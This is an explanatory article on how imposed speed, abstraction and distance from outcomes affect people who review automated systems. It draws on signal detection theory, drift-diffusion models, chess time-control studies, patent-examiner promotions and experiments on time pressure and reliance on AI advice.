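# How speed, abstraction and distance from outcomes affect human decisions in automated systems

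## What makes a decision good, and where people decide in automated systems

Automated systems propose payments, flag medical scans and score the risk that a defendant will offend again. The organisations that run them usually keep a person in the process to catch mistakes. That person often decides at a pace the machine sets, from a summary or a score rather than the case itself, and without seeing the consequences. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, trace research on such work back through decades of studies in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. They link the recent interest partly to Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems.

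A hospital might use software to read each supplier's invoice, match it to an order and propose payment, which a clerk then approves or rejects. Most invoices are sound, but a few are duplicates, forgeries or bills for goods that never arrived. The clerk is a reviewer, a person who must approve, reject or correct what an automated system proposes or does.

### In the loop, on the loop, over the loop

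The clerk decides before the software acts, which engineers call being "in the loop". If the software instead pays by itself while she watches a list of payments and can halt any that look wrong, she is "on the loop". The finance director sees no invoices but sets the amount above which the software must ask for approval, and reads the monthly error figures. That position is "over the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses this division and adds that each position has advantages and disadvantages.

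Part of the cost lies in the default: what happens to a case if the reviewer finds no reason to act. When the clerk is in the loop, an invoice she never opens stays unpaid. When she is on the loop, it goes out with the rest, and a lapse of attention pays the forger. (A clerk who presses "approve" out of habit has reversed her default without anyone touching the software.)

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that oversight during operation can matter most, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. This applies to single cases, but some faults show only across many. A radiologist can correct an AI-drafted report for one patient, but someone has to monitor many scans to notice that the model's performance has drifted or that it treats one group of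 patients worse than another. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight from what they call systemic oversight, where the remedy is to retrain or redesign the system. They add that a person in any position can intervene only if she understands that something is wrong and has the power to change it.

### A good decision can end badly

Decision quality is how good a choice is given what the decider could have known when making it, regardless of how it turned out. If the clerk approves an invoice that looks right in every respect but is forged, the decision may have been good even though the outcome was bad.

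*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) gives researchers a way to score decisions. A decision problem has an uncertain state θ (whether an invoice is good or bad), a signal about that state (what the screen shows), a set of possible actions, and a scoring rule S that gives each action a value in each state. An ideal decider uses the signal to form a probability distribution q over the states and picks the action a with the highest expected score, E[S(a, θ)], where θ follows q. That action is the benchmark, whatever the state turns out to be. In the paper's example, someone who takes an umbrella because of the forecast has not made a mistake just because the day stays dry.

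Expected loss is the same calculation with the sign reversed. Suppose paying a bad invoice loses 10 units, rejecting a good one loses 1, and correct decisions lose nothing. If p is the probability that an invoice is bad, approving it has an expected loss of 10p and rejecting it has an expected loss of 1 − p. The clerk should reject the invoice when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. Approving an invoice with an 8% chance of being bad is therefore the right decision, even in the 8% of cases where it leads to a loss.

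People tend to rate the same decision more highly when it turns out well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, told 692 participants about a man with a heart condition who could have a bypass operation. It would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of patients. Everyone read the same medical facts, but the story varied in whether the patient or his physician chose the operation and whether it succeeded or failed. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated a physician's decision to operate at 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure. Even those who said that outcomes should not count rated decisions 0.64 standard deviations higher after success than after failure.

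It is a mistake for a manager to judge the clerk by one forged invoice, because a single outcome depends partly on luck. A long record is better evidence, since luck averages out over many cases. According to the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), the right play in poker often loses the hand, and players use the disparaging word "resulting" for judging a play by the loss. The same guide counts timeliness as part of a good decision, so a scoring rule that ignores delay will rate slow reviewers too highly.

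"Could have known" is ambiguous, because it can refer to the information a person was shown or to everything on file. Hullman and colleagues judge people against the information they received. But the clerk's screen may leave out the delivery note that would have exposed the forgery, so she can use the screen perfectly and still pay. It helps to calculate the best score anyone could get from the screen and the best score anyone could get from the full file. The difference between these two benchmarks shows how much the display lowers the best possible score. The clerk is responsible only for how far she falls below the screen's benchmark.

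Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that reported flaws in human judgement, Hullman and colleagues found that only 10 gave participants in at least one condition enough information to identify the best response. In the other 29, participants may have been solving a different problem from the one the researchers scored.

### Misses, false alarms and discrimination

Paying a bad invoice is a miss, and stopping a good one is a false alarm. Accuracy, the share of all cases the clerk gets right, doesn't distinguish between these errors and misleads when bad cases are rare. If 10% of invoices are bad, a clerk who approves everything without looking is right 90% of the time.

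Signal detection theory offers a way out. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* explains, accuracy reflects both how well a person can tell two kinds of case apart and how cautiously she sets her threshold for responding, and the theory measures each on its own. Picture every invoice as giving the clerk some impression of wrongness. Good invoices scatter around a low value and bad ones around a higher value, in two overlapping bell curves, and she stops whatever exceeds her threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the peaks in units of the curves' spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

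d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here H is the hit rate (the share of bad invoices she stops) and FA is the share of good invoices she stops. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.2) = −0.84. A positive c means she is reluctant to stop invoices.

Suppose that in March the clerk stops 80% of bad invoices and 20% of good ones. Her d′ is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. In June she stops only 50% of the bad invoices, but she also stops only 4.6% of the good ones, so her d′ is 0 + 1.68 = 1.68. She still tells good invoices from bad as well as she did in March, but she has become less willing to stop an invoice. In September she again stops 50% of the bad invoices, but her false alarms are back at 20%, so her d′ has fallen to 0.84. The table gives the results for 1,000 invoices, of which 100 are bad, with the costs used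 above.

| Month | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Accuracy | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 80% | 380 |
| June | 50% | 4.6% | 1.68 | 0.84 | 91% | 542 |
| September | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.42 | 77% | 680 |

A rise in misses alone therefore does not show that a reviewer sees less well or is doing a worse job. Accuracy is highest in June and loss is lowest in March, but if a miss counted for less than about 4.6 false alarms, June would have the lowest loss too. People can adjust their criterion to such payoffs, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes, so telling the clerk how much harm forgeries do might be enough to reverse the change in her criterion in June. It would do little for September, when she needs better information, more time or rest.

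The pattern also appears outside fictional offices. In *You shall not pass*, an experiment on spotting fake identity cards, the rarity of fakes had no detectable effect on d′ but shifted the criterion, which was laxest among participants who saw the fewest fakes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes the same framework for people who check AI output for inaccuracy or unfairness, though checking for unfairness requires someone to choose a standard of fairness first.

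The formulas for these measures make the simplifying assumption that both curves have the same spread. A more practical problem is that using them requires knowing which approved cases should have been stopped. An office that investigates only the invoices it stops can count its false alarms but not its misses.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion, or on the lack of a warning, over other available evidence. The clerk shows it if she pays an invoice because the software marks it "matched", although the bank details in front of her are plainly wrong, or if she overlooks an obvious duplicate because no warning appeared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of both errors with older automation, in aviation and monitoring tasks, and of the bias in AI-assisted work such as medical diagnosis. The size of the bias appears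 to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

A person can agree with a machine without being biased. If the software is right more often than a clerk and she has nothing else to go on, she should follow it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a stricter test for bias, used in pathology, which counts the cases where a person first judges correctly, then switches after seeing a wrong output. This isolates the harm from bad suggestions but misses the harm caused when the software fails to flag something.

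Some well-known examples fall short of this test. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool that classified suspects as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation and frequently followed the tool, which the EDPS treats as a classic case of automation bias. It may be one, but officers and the tool would also agree frequently if both were usually right, or both wrong for the same reasons.

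People can also trust a machine too little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted a person's answer, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. If we count following correct advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm, d′ is about 0.43 and c is about 0.63, which means that people were weak at telling right advice from wrong and leaned towards rejecting it. The AI was right in 77% of cases overall, so this lean made them less accurate. However, these people had their own answers to defend, which a reviewer who sees the machine's proposal first may not have.

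In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make a similar split, measured in payoff. Appropriate reliance is usually defined as accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. They object that this definition doesn't separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. Their lower benchmark is the score from always following whichever of human and AI is better on average, and their upper benchmark is the score of an ideal decider who chooses between the two case by case. Suppose these benchmarks are 80 and 90, and a reviewer scores 82. If an ideal decider who followed the AI as often as she does would score 87, then she loses 3 points by following it too often or too seldom, and 5 by following it in the wrong cases.

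### Five conditions that vary separately

Imposed speed is a time limit or workload set from outside rather than chosen by the decider. It matters because gathering evidence takes time, and stopping early tends to make decisions less accurate. Speed can be imposed without abstraction or distance from outcomes. For example, a blitz chess player has only minutes for a whole game but sees every piece on the board and experiences any loss directly.

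Abstraction means showing a case in a reduced form, such as a score, code, summary or map symbol, that makes different cases look the same. Two invoices with a risk score of 12 look alike to the clerk even if one is a late bill from a regular supplier and the other is a forgery. Someone with diabetes who sets her own insulin dose from a glucose reading also decides from a single number, but she can take a moment to think, and the dose affects her own body.

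Distance from outcomes is how far a decision-maker is separated from the results of a decision, whether in space, time, social relation, number of steps, or who bears the consequences. A judge who has heard every witness and takes a week to decide on a sentence is still distant from the outcome in this last sense, because someone else goes to prison.

Observability is how well a person can work out the true state of a system from its displays and records. It differs from abstraction because the clerk might see the whole invoice and still be unable to tell that the software's supplier list is a month out of date. When observability is poor, people who mostly watch automation more easily lose track of what it is doing, which is called the "out-of-the-loop" problem. A person can have good observability without learning the results of their decisions. For example, a night nurse may see every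 reading on the ward's monitors but never hear how the patients did after they went home.

Feedback is information about results that reaches the person who made the decision. A gambler at a slot machine gets feedback within seconds of every pull but cannot learn anything from it about the state of the machine. A clerk who hears each month which payments were fraudulent, but cannot see which checks the software ran, is not much better able to tell when to doubt the software.

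## Speed: time limits and time freely chosen

Suppose the clerk approves two invoices in ten seconds each. The first came from a supplier she has dealt with for years, and she saw at once that it was in order. The second was unfamiliar, but forty more were waiting and she had a quota to meet. The software logs ten seconds for both, although time pressure affected only the second decision. Anyone using such a log to study whether speed does harm also needs to know how much time the person had available.

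### How evidence builds up

Psychologists often describe quick choices between two options with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a clerk checking an invoice starts with no evidence either way, so her running total is zero. Each detail she reads moves the total up, towards "sound", or down, towards "bad". For a sound invoice, the total rises at an average rate v, called the drift, with random noise of strength s because some details are misleading. A bad invoice works the same way, except that the drift is downward. She approves the invoice when the total reaches +a and rejects it when the total reaches −a, so a represents how much evidence she requires before deciding.

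*Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* gives the formulas for errors and decision time, which in this notation are:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(va/s²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the quantity inside it grows. The decision time leaves out the seconds she needs to open the file and press a button. In the table, s = 1 and one unit of time is one minute.

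| Invoice and level of care | Drift v | Bound a | Accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, usual care | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Ordinary, hurried | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| Ordinary, extra care | 1 | 2 | 98% | 1.93 |
| Easy, usual care | 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| Hard, usual care | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |

A reviewer who spends more time on an ordinary invoice is more accurate, with diminishing returns. Moving from hurried to usual care takes about half a minute and adds 15 percentage points of accuracy, while moving from usual to extra care takes more than a minute and adds 10. But if she takes the same care with invoices that differ in difficulty, more time goes with lower accuracy, because she decides the easy ones in half the time and gets more of them right.

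Now suppose half her invoices are easy and half are hard. Her manager sees in the log that her quick decisions were usually the better ones and tells her to speed up. If she halves her bound, her accuracy drops from 98% to 88% on the easy invoices and from 73% to 62% on the hard ones. Her quick decisions are still better than her slow ones, even though she is now less accurate on both kinds of invoice.

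### Who decides when to stop

Unlike a lower bound, a deadline stops the clerk at a set moment, however much evidence she has found. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, show why accuracy under a deadline rises with the time allowed. If she must answer at time t and picks whichever side her total is on, her accuracy is Φ(v√t/s), where Φ converts a position on the standard normal curve into a proportion (the inverse of the function z used for d′).

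With v = s = 1 and a cut-off at 0.76 minutes, a clerk on a fixed timer gets 81% of invoices right. A clerk who stops when she has seen enough also averages 0.76 minutes on these invoices, but she gets 88% right. To match her, the clerk on the timer would need 1.39 minutes for every invoice, because some of the fixed time is spent on cases that are already settled while others are cut off too early. So if an office has to limit time, a daily workload that clerks can divide as they like should reduce accuracy less than a countdown on each case, even when the average time is the same.

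Fudenberg and colleagues prove that when decision-makers choose when to stop and cases are equally difficult, accuracy at each decision time depends on how the bound (the amount of evidence required to decide) changes over time. A constant bound makes accuracy the same at every decision time, a shrinking bound makes later decisions less accurate, and a growing bound makes them more accurate.

Someone who doesn't know beforehand how hard a case is has good reason to lower her bound, the amount of evidence she needs to decide, as time passes. If the evidence still barely favours either option after a long search, the two are probably close and further search is unlikely to settle the matter. Under assumptions that include a constant penalty per unit of time and correct beliefs about how far options usually differ, Fudenberg and colleagues find that the best bound eventually falls towards zero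 in proportion to 1/t. *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (2019) extends the result to people who also choose which option to study at each moment, and again finds that earlier decisions are at least as accurate as later ones.

This reasoning applies better to a choice between two snacks than to a search for forgeries. If two snacks are hard to rank, picking the wrong one matters little. A subtle forgery harms the office as much as a crude one, so the clerk has less reason to give up on it.

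Older experiments fit the distinction between choosing when to stop and being made to stop. Fudenberg and colleagues cite work by Swensson and by Luce in which people's slower answers were less accurate under normal conditions, but more accurate when the experimenters rewarded speed.

Hurrying can also be the right policy. Suppose the clerk needs an extra minute to handle each invoice, earns a point for each correct decision and loses nothing for a wrong one. With ordinary invoices, she earns 0.59 points a minute at the hurried bound, 0.50 with usual care and 0.34 with extra care. If she instead loses a point for each error, usual care is best, earning 0.43 points a minute against 0.38 for hurrying. How fast she should work therefore depends on the penalty for errors and on what other work is waiting.

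The diffusion model simplifies how haste affects people's decisions. In *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* (Rafiei and Rahnev, 2021), 20 people each judged 5,000 times which way a striped patch tilted after seeing it for 33 milliseconds. The experiment varied difficulty through five levels of contrast, and speed pressure through five levels of penalty for slow answers. The main analysis excluded five people who could not answer fast enough under the harshest penalty. The other 15 showed modest discrimination (d′ of 0.93) when they took 384 milliseconds on average, but were close to guessing (d′ of 0.15) when they took 277.

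When Rafiei and Rahnev let all the model's parameters vary, speed pressure changed every one of them, although the usual account holds that it lowers only the bound. Even then, the model fit the data imperfectly. The table above represents haste by changing only the bound, so it is a guide to the direction of the effect, but its exact percentages would not apply to a real office.

### Fast moves and short clocks in chess

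Records of professional chess games show both how long a player chooses to spend on each move and how much time she has left for the rest of the game. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2026) analysed more than 215,000 moves from about 3,600 in-person games between players rated 2,500 or higher, roughly grandmaster strength. Classical games gave each player at least two hours. Rapid games typically gave 15 minutes and blitz games three, with a few seconds added for each move.

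They left out each player's first 15 moves, which professionals often play from memory. They then checked every remaining move against the choice of Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human, searching to a depth of 22 moves. A move counted as good if it was the one Stockfish preferred, whoever went on to win. That makes it a measure of decision quality in the sense used here, although a player who chose an almost equally strong alternative scored zero. (The results held when they measured how much worse the chosen move was.)

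The analysis compared moves by the same player within the same game. It also adjusted for the move number, which side had the better position, and the time left on the clock. It measured difficulty indirectly, by the number of positions the program had to search and by the gap in value between the best and second-best moves.

Faster moves were better, and in classical games each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a fall of 1.8 percentage points in the chance of finding the best one. The fall was 10.8 points a minute in rapid chess and 55 in blitz, where it works out to about 0.9 points a second. These figures differ mostly because a minute is a much larger part of a blitz game. When Sunde and colleagues sorted the moves in each format into ten equal groups from fastest to slowest, quality fell steadily and by similar amounts in all three formats, so a few obvious replies played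 instantly could not explain the pattern.

Players made better moves when they had more time left. Among moves that took equally long, an extra minute on the clock was associated with a rise of 0.08 points in classical chess, 0.6 in rapid and 2.2 in blitz. In an interview published by his university in Munich, LMU (2026), Sunde distinguishes between spending time and having time.

Sunde and colleagues favour an explanation based on how difficult the player finds each position. Two positions may require the same amount of computer search, yet a particular grandmaster may see what to do much faster in one than in the other. She moves at once in the position she understands, but in the other she thinks for a long time and is more likely to make a mistake. This is the same mixture of easy and hard cases as in the invoice example, and the program's measures capture only part of the difficulty.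 The researchers note that the data fit models in which players begin unsure how the options compare, but not a standard drift-diffusion model with a known difficulty.

The evidence on time pressure is weaker than the evidence on fast moves. Players were not randomly assigned their remaining time, but ran short because of how they had spent it earlier in the game. The link between remaining time and move quality appears only after adjusting for time spent on the move. In blitz, that link was no longer clearly different from zero once the analysis let the effect of thinking time vary with the situation.

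A better test compares the same players under two time limits. In 1998 and 1999 the tournament at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands held a blitz event alongside its standard one, and 20 grandmasters played in both. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, matched 104 pairs of games between the same opponents. Players had about three minutes a move in the standard games and 7.5 seconds in blitz. Vidulich and Tsang counted any move worse than the program's choice as a blunder and measured its size in pawns, the usual unit of advantage in chess.

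Blunders rose from 20% of moves in standard chess games to 27% in blitz, and the average loss per blunder grew from 0.98 to 1.45 pawns. As a result, the expected loss per move rose from 0.20 to 0.38 pawns, and it was higher in blitz for 18 of the 20 players. Both opponents were in a hurry, so the positions they reached will have differed from those in standard games, but this comparison does not depend on players choosing when to think.

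Vidulich and Tsang also found both effects of speed within single games. They studied moves 21 to 45 in 11 world championship matches in which each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves. Moves that took less than a minute had a lower expected loss than slower ones, except from move 36 to move 40, just before the deadline, when the expected loss on fast moves rose sharply. After move 40 the players received more time, slowed down and blundered less.

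Players blundered least often on fast moves, but those blunders tended to be large, worth more than a pawn. As thinking time increased, blunders became more frequent but smaller. Vidulich and Tsang suggest that players used the extra time to avoid the worst mistakes in difficult positions. For a reviewer whose rare errors can have very serious consequences, the size of her errors could matter more than their frequency.

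### When experts lose little

Vidulich and Tsang review the chess studies usually cited as evidence that expertise consists mostly of recognising familiar patterns quickly, and find them less convincing than their reputation suggests. If this influential view is right, a short time limit should affect an expert's decisions very little.

In a study of chess, Burns found that players' rankings in five-minute games accounted for between 64% and 81% of the variation in their rankings at slower chess, but rankings can stay the same while everybody plays worse. Calderwood and colleagues reported that three masters seemed immune to time pressure, but the expert who graded their moves could not tell the masters from much weaker players even in the slow games. Garry Kasparov's results when he played several strong opponents at once matched a rating of 2,646, compared with his usual 2,750. Gobet and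 Simon considered this a small loss, although a drop of that size would have moved the best player in the world to around sixtieth place.

Still, the chess players at Wijk aan Zee kept most of their accuracy when they played faster. With about one twenty-fourth of their usual time per move, they avoided blunders on 73% of moves, compared with 80% in the slow games. Few people could work 24 times faster and keep that much of their accuracy. Whether the loss is small depends on the consequences of the additional blunders.

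An experiment by Moxley and colleagues, which Vidulich and Tsang describe, helps to show when experts can safely decide quickly. Chess players had five minutes to find the best move in a position while thinking aloud, and the researchers compared the first move each player mentioned with the one finally chosen. The stronger players kept their first move 73% of the time in easy positions but only 22% of the time in hard ones, where their final moves were clearly better than their first.

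This also counts against Sunde's stronger claim in the LMU interview that the extra minutes "simply cannot fix" a player's difficulty. His data show that longer thought is associated with worse moves, but not what the same player would have chosen in the same position after less thought. Moxley's study came close to making that comparison, and thinking longer helped its players.

Speed does little harm to an expert's decisions when she recognises the case, past cases have given her feedback to learn from, and she is free to slow down for cases she doesn't recognise. A quota that removes this freedom does most of its harm on the hard cases, and that harm may go unnoticed for some time if most cases are easy.

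### Patent examiners with half the time

A reviewer in a hurry can often do nothing and let the case go through, while a chess player in a hurry still has to choose a move. The best field evidence on what happens when reviewers are rushed comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office.

A patent examiner reads an application and searches earlier patents and publications to judge whether the invention is new and not obvious. The work takes 19 hours on average. The patent office sets the hours according to the technical field and the examiner's pay grade, and each promotion cuts them by 10% to 15%. For compound tools, one of the simplest fields, an examiner at grade GS-7 has 19.7 hours per application and one at GS-14 has 10.2. For artificial intelligence, the hours fall from 45.1 to 23.4 between the same grades.

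In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) used patent examiners' promotions to study how review time affects grants, with data on about 9,000 examiners and 1.4 million applications. As examiners rose from GS-7 to GS-14 and their time per application roughly halved, the share of applications they granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points. The average grant rate was 68%. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving every examiner as much time as a GS-7 gets would lead to 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year.

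People who win promotion may have been more generous from the start, so Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner with herself at earlier grades. That comparison gives the 19-point figure. Promoted examiners are also more experienced, but examiners with equal years of service are often at different grades, which let Frakes and Wasserman adjust for experience. After they did so in two-year blocks, the rise from GS-7 to GS-14 was still 10.8 points. It was 9.3 points among the smaller group whose whole climb between those grades fell within the data.

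Changes in grant rates within each grade are harder to explain by experience. Rates jumped when examiners were promoted, then declined while they stayed at the same grade. By the ninth year at GS-14, the rate was about 7 percentage points below its level on arrival. If seniority made examiners lenient, the rate should have kept rising. Pay increases within a grade, which bring no cut in review hours, did not raise it either.

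Lighter supervision is a more serious rival explanation, because examiners gain the power to sign off their own work in the last two promotions. Grant rates also rose after earlier promotions, which brought no formal change in supervision, but managers may have informally relaxed their checks. Rejections for obviousness fell the most. These take longer than rejections on other grounds, because an examiner usually has to find several earlier documents and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. An examiner who was slacking, rather than short of time, would have had less reason to cut back on those in particular.

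More grants don't necessarily mean worse decisions, since examiners with plenty of time might have been too strict. Frakes and Wasserman assume they were not, and look for signs of quality in the patents themselves. After four years, owners were 21 percentage points less likely to renew patents granted by GS-14 examiners than patents granted by GS-7 examiners. But renewal mostly reflects a patent's commercial value, which is only loosely related to whether it should have been granted.

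In their follow-up, *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, Frakes and Wasserman (2020) used a better measure. They checked whether the European Patent Office, which has similar legal standards and a reputation for careful examination, allowed the same drug patent applications. They concentrated on "secondary" patents, which cover features such as a drug's dosage or how a patient takes it. After US examiners were promoted, the share of their secondary patents that the European office also allowed fell by about 10 percentage points.

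Patents on active ingredients showed no such fall. In those patents, a chemical structure defines the invention clearly and makes the search easier. The fall was also larger when the American examiner could not have seen Europe's search report. In 2010, when the Office gave every examiner two more hours per application, the signs of validity improved for secondary patents. That reform did not involve promotion, experience or supervision, so it is the strongest evidence that time itself made a difference. The active-ingredient result shows that a cut in time does little harm when the examiner didn't need all of it.

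Frakes and Wasserman accept that skilled examiners need less time than beginners, but think the Office cuts their time too deeply and too suddenly. In a law journal summary of their work, they suggest smaller reductions, phased in over a year, because grant rates decline within each grade, which may mean that examiners gradually learn to work within their new hours.

### Why haste favours the default

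The law presumes that a patent application meets the requirements. An examiner must find and write down a reason to refuse it, and must grant the patent if she runs out of time without one. Only refusal requires evidence, so a shorter search mostly produces wrongful grants. In the ordinary drift-diffusion model, the two decision bounds are equally far from the starting point, so both choices require the same amount of evidence and a person in a hurry makes more mistakes in both directions.

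In the clerk's example, halving the time to check invoices can more than double the loss. Suppose the software pays every invoice unless she finds a flaw, and that with the full time she finds the flaw in 80% of bad invoices. If she is equally likely to find a remaining flaw in each minute of searching, she catches 55% in half the time, and the second half would have caught 55% of the rest. Her false alarms do not increase, since she stops only invoices she can show to be wrong. With 100 bad invoices in 1,000 and the costs used earlier, misses rise from 20 to 45 and the loss rises from 200 units to about 450.

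If the default is reversed, the software holds every invoice until she has confirmed that the goods arrived. The forgers then get nothing, but honest suppliers wait for their money. If her search for confirmation works at the same rate, cutting her time in half raises the number of good invoices left unpaid from 180 to about 400 out of 900. At one unit of loss for each, the total damage is about the same as under the original default, but it falls on different people. An office that can't give its reviewers enough time can at least choose which of these mistakes it would rather make.

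This depends on it taking more work to reject the default than to accept it. A guard who can turn visitors away without giving a reason may become stricter when the queue grows, if refusing is quicker than checking. Patent examiners have to argue for a refusal, and many reviewers of automated systems similarly have to fill in a form to object but can approve with one click. If the machine has also proposed an answer, accepting it is usually the quickest way to finish the case.

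## Checking machine output at the machine's pace

Most people who review automated systems see the machine's answer before they form their own. The software has marked an invoice "matched" before the clerk opens it, or a programming assistant shows the command it is about to run. The reviewer has to catch the machine's errors, which are usually few, in a long stream of cases that arrive at a rate she doesn't control. Reviewers in a hurry are more inclined to accept the machine's answer, their attention can fade over a long session, and they miss rare errors more often than common ones.

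### A ready answer under time pressure

In the drift-diffusion model, a suggestion can work as a head start. Suppose the word "matched" starts the clerk's running total at z = 0.25 instead of zero, and the software puts that word on every invoice, including the bad ones. Her chance of approving a bad invoice is then:

(exp(2v(a + z)/s²) − 1) / (exp(4va/s²) − 1)

The same formula, with z subtracted from a in the numerator, gives her chance of stopping a good invoice. The table uses the same 1,000 invoices and costs as before. It assumes the invoices are ordinary (v = s = 1) and compares the bounds for usual care (a = 1) and hurried work (a = 0.5).

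| Care | Label | Bad invoices approved | Good invoices stopped | Mistakes | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | None | 12% | 12% | 119 | 226 |
| Usual | "Matched" | 21% | 6% | 79 | 267 |
| Hurried | None | 27% | 27% | 269 | 511 |
| Hurried | "Matched" | 54% | 10% | 146 | 636 |

The label adds 9 percentage points to the clerk's miss rate when she takes her usual care and 28 when she hurries. She needs less evidence to approve an invoice when she hurries, so the label, which counts as the same amount of evidence in both cases, supplies half of what she needs instead of a quarter. She still makes fewer mistakes overall with the label, because most invoices are good. An office that only counted mistakes would conclude that the label helped, even though the loss went up.

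Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in an early experiment, reported in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. They recruited people online to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a page of logical rules to a list of symptoms. An AI adviser recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one the remaining 20%. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the AI's inferior or wrong answers that a participant also gave.

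In the main comparison, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either without a clock or with timers showing a recommended time of one minute per alien. When the advice appeared with the question, overreliance was 41% without timers and 59% with them. When people had to answer alone before seeing the advice, it was 36% without timers and 44% with them.

These participants lost little accuracy by relying more on the AI. Those who saw the advice first cut their time from 76 seconds to 41, and their accuracy score fell only from 77% to 74%. People with no AI sped up by a similar amount, but their score fell from 66% to 51%. Copying an adviser that is usually right is a reasonable way to save time, as long as the copied errors don't do too much harm.

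A previous experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, found no significant rise in overreliance under time pressure (51% to 56%). Participants alternated between timed and untimed blocks, and after a timed block they kept working fast even without a time limit. This carry-over would have hidden some of the effect. It also suggests that a busy week could keep affecting reviewers after the backlog clears.

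Time pressure doesn't always make people rely more on the machine. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and others in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less. Both results make sense if people in a hurry tend to stick with whichever answer is already in front of them, which in this case was their own.

*Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathology experiment whose strict test for automation bias appeared earlier, moved the question to professionals. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 people who work in pathology estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They worked alone at first, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round came with a 10-second countdown. The measure of reliance was:

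|F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

I is the person's independent estimate, A is the AI's estimate, and F is the person's final estimate. The result is 0 for someone who keeps their first estimate and 1 for someone who adopts the AI's. Mean reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). The formula ignores direction, so someone who moved away from the AI's estimate would also appear to rely on it. However, a regression that accounts for direction gave a similar result, with the weight on the AI's estimate rising from 0.41 to 0.48.

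Some of that shift may have been sensible, because people should give more weight to advice when their own judgement is less accurate. Without AI, participants' estimates were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points when they had time and 15.3 under the countdown. With AI, the average errors were 11.7 and 12.2 points, so the hurried experts with AI did slightly better than the unhurried ones without it, though they had also seen the images before.

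The harm was concentrated in cases where a participant had been right alone but then followed the AI to a wrong answer. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for a genetic test. Participants switched from right to wrong in 19 of 280 judgements (about 7%) in each condition, with and without the countdown. The average error in those cases was 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without it. Nineteen cases per condition are too few to show that haste makes such errors larger, or that it leaves their number unchanged. *Stuck on Suggestions* also acknowledges that a countdown on each image may affect people differently from a tray of waiting slides.

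### Long watches

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory version of their job, described in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025). Observers watched a pointer step round a blank white background like a clock hand and reported the occasional double jump. Detections fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

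Mackworth found that a half-hour break, an interruption such as a telephone call, or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that urging people to pay more attention had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers become more reluctant to report a signal, which is a change in criterion. In the same year J. Mackworth and Taylor found that observers became worse at telling signals from non-signals. Later researchers suggested that the rate of events explains the difference. In their account, the change is mainly in criterion when events are slow, and observers lose more of their ability to discriminate as events speed up. Klein and Feltmate report that recent work has challenged the evidence for lost discrimination.

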